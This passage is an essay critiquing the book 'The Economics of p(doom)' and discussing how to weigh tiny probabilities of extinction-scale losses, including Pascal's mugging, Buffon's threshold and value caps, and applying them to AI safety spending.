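*The Economics of p(doom)* concludes that the world invests alarmingly little in AI safety, but its model supports this only in part. A high willingness to pay for lower risk makes a safety programme worthwhile if it works, but there is very little evidence on how much a billion dollars of research would reduce the chance of an AI takeover. The model also can't show whether the risk is large, because it takes the risk as an input.

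### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

A common objection to this reasoning is that it would justify any cost to prevent a large enough loss. If extinction would rule out 80 trillion future lives, a measure with a 1 in 1 billion chance of preventing it would save 80,000 lives in expectation. With a larger estimate of the future population, an even smaller chance would save as many. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates the problem with an unarmed mugger who persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can promise a reward big enough to make the gamble look worthwhile.

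One way to handle very small probabilities is to ignore those below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day. But whether a risk falls below the threshold depends on how someone divides it up. An annual extinction risk of 1 in 1 million is below Buffon's threshold every year, yet it adds up to about 1% over 10,000 years.

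Capping value, as the growth model does, also stops the mugger, because no reward can then be large enough. But beyond some point, saving another billion lives would add almost no value. A third remedy is to become more sceptical as the promised reward grows. This works well against muggers, who can promise any reward they like, but it isn't obvious how to apply it to the size of humanity's future, which nobody made up to persuade us.

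The Pascal's mugging objection, that tiny probabilities of enormous losses should not dominate decisions, matters for colliders, where a safety argument may leave a risk of one in a billion or less. It has little force against estimates of 1% or more. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive is an expected 82 million deaths, without counting future people. If a $1 billion programme reduced that risk by a thousandth, from 1% to 0.999%, it would save an expected 82,000 lives at about $12,000 each, far less than rich countries spend to prevent a road death. People also routinely insure their homes against fires that are less likely than 1 in 100 a year, and this is considered reasonable.

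The programme in this example still has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference between extinction and survival. The chance that any particular seat belt will save a life is also small. Both differ from Pascal's mugging because there is evidence that the danger exists and that the measure reduces it. A 1% estimate of extinction risk from AI needs the same kind of evidence. If someone chose 1% only because extinction would be so terrible, and not because of anything known about the technology, the estimate would be as unsupported as the mugger's claim, even though the probability is larger.
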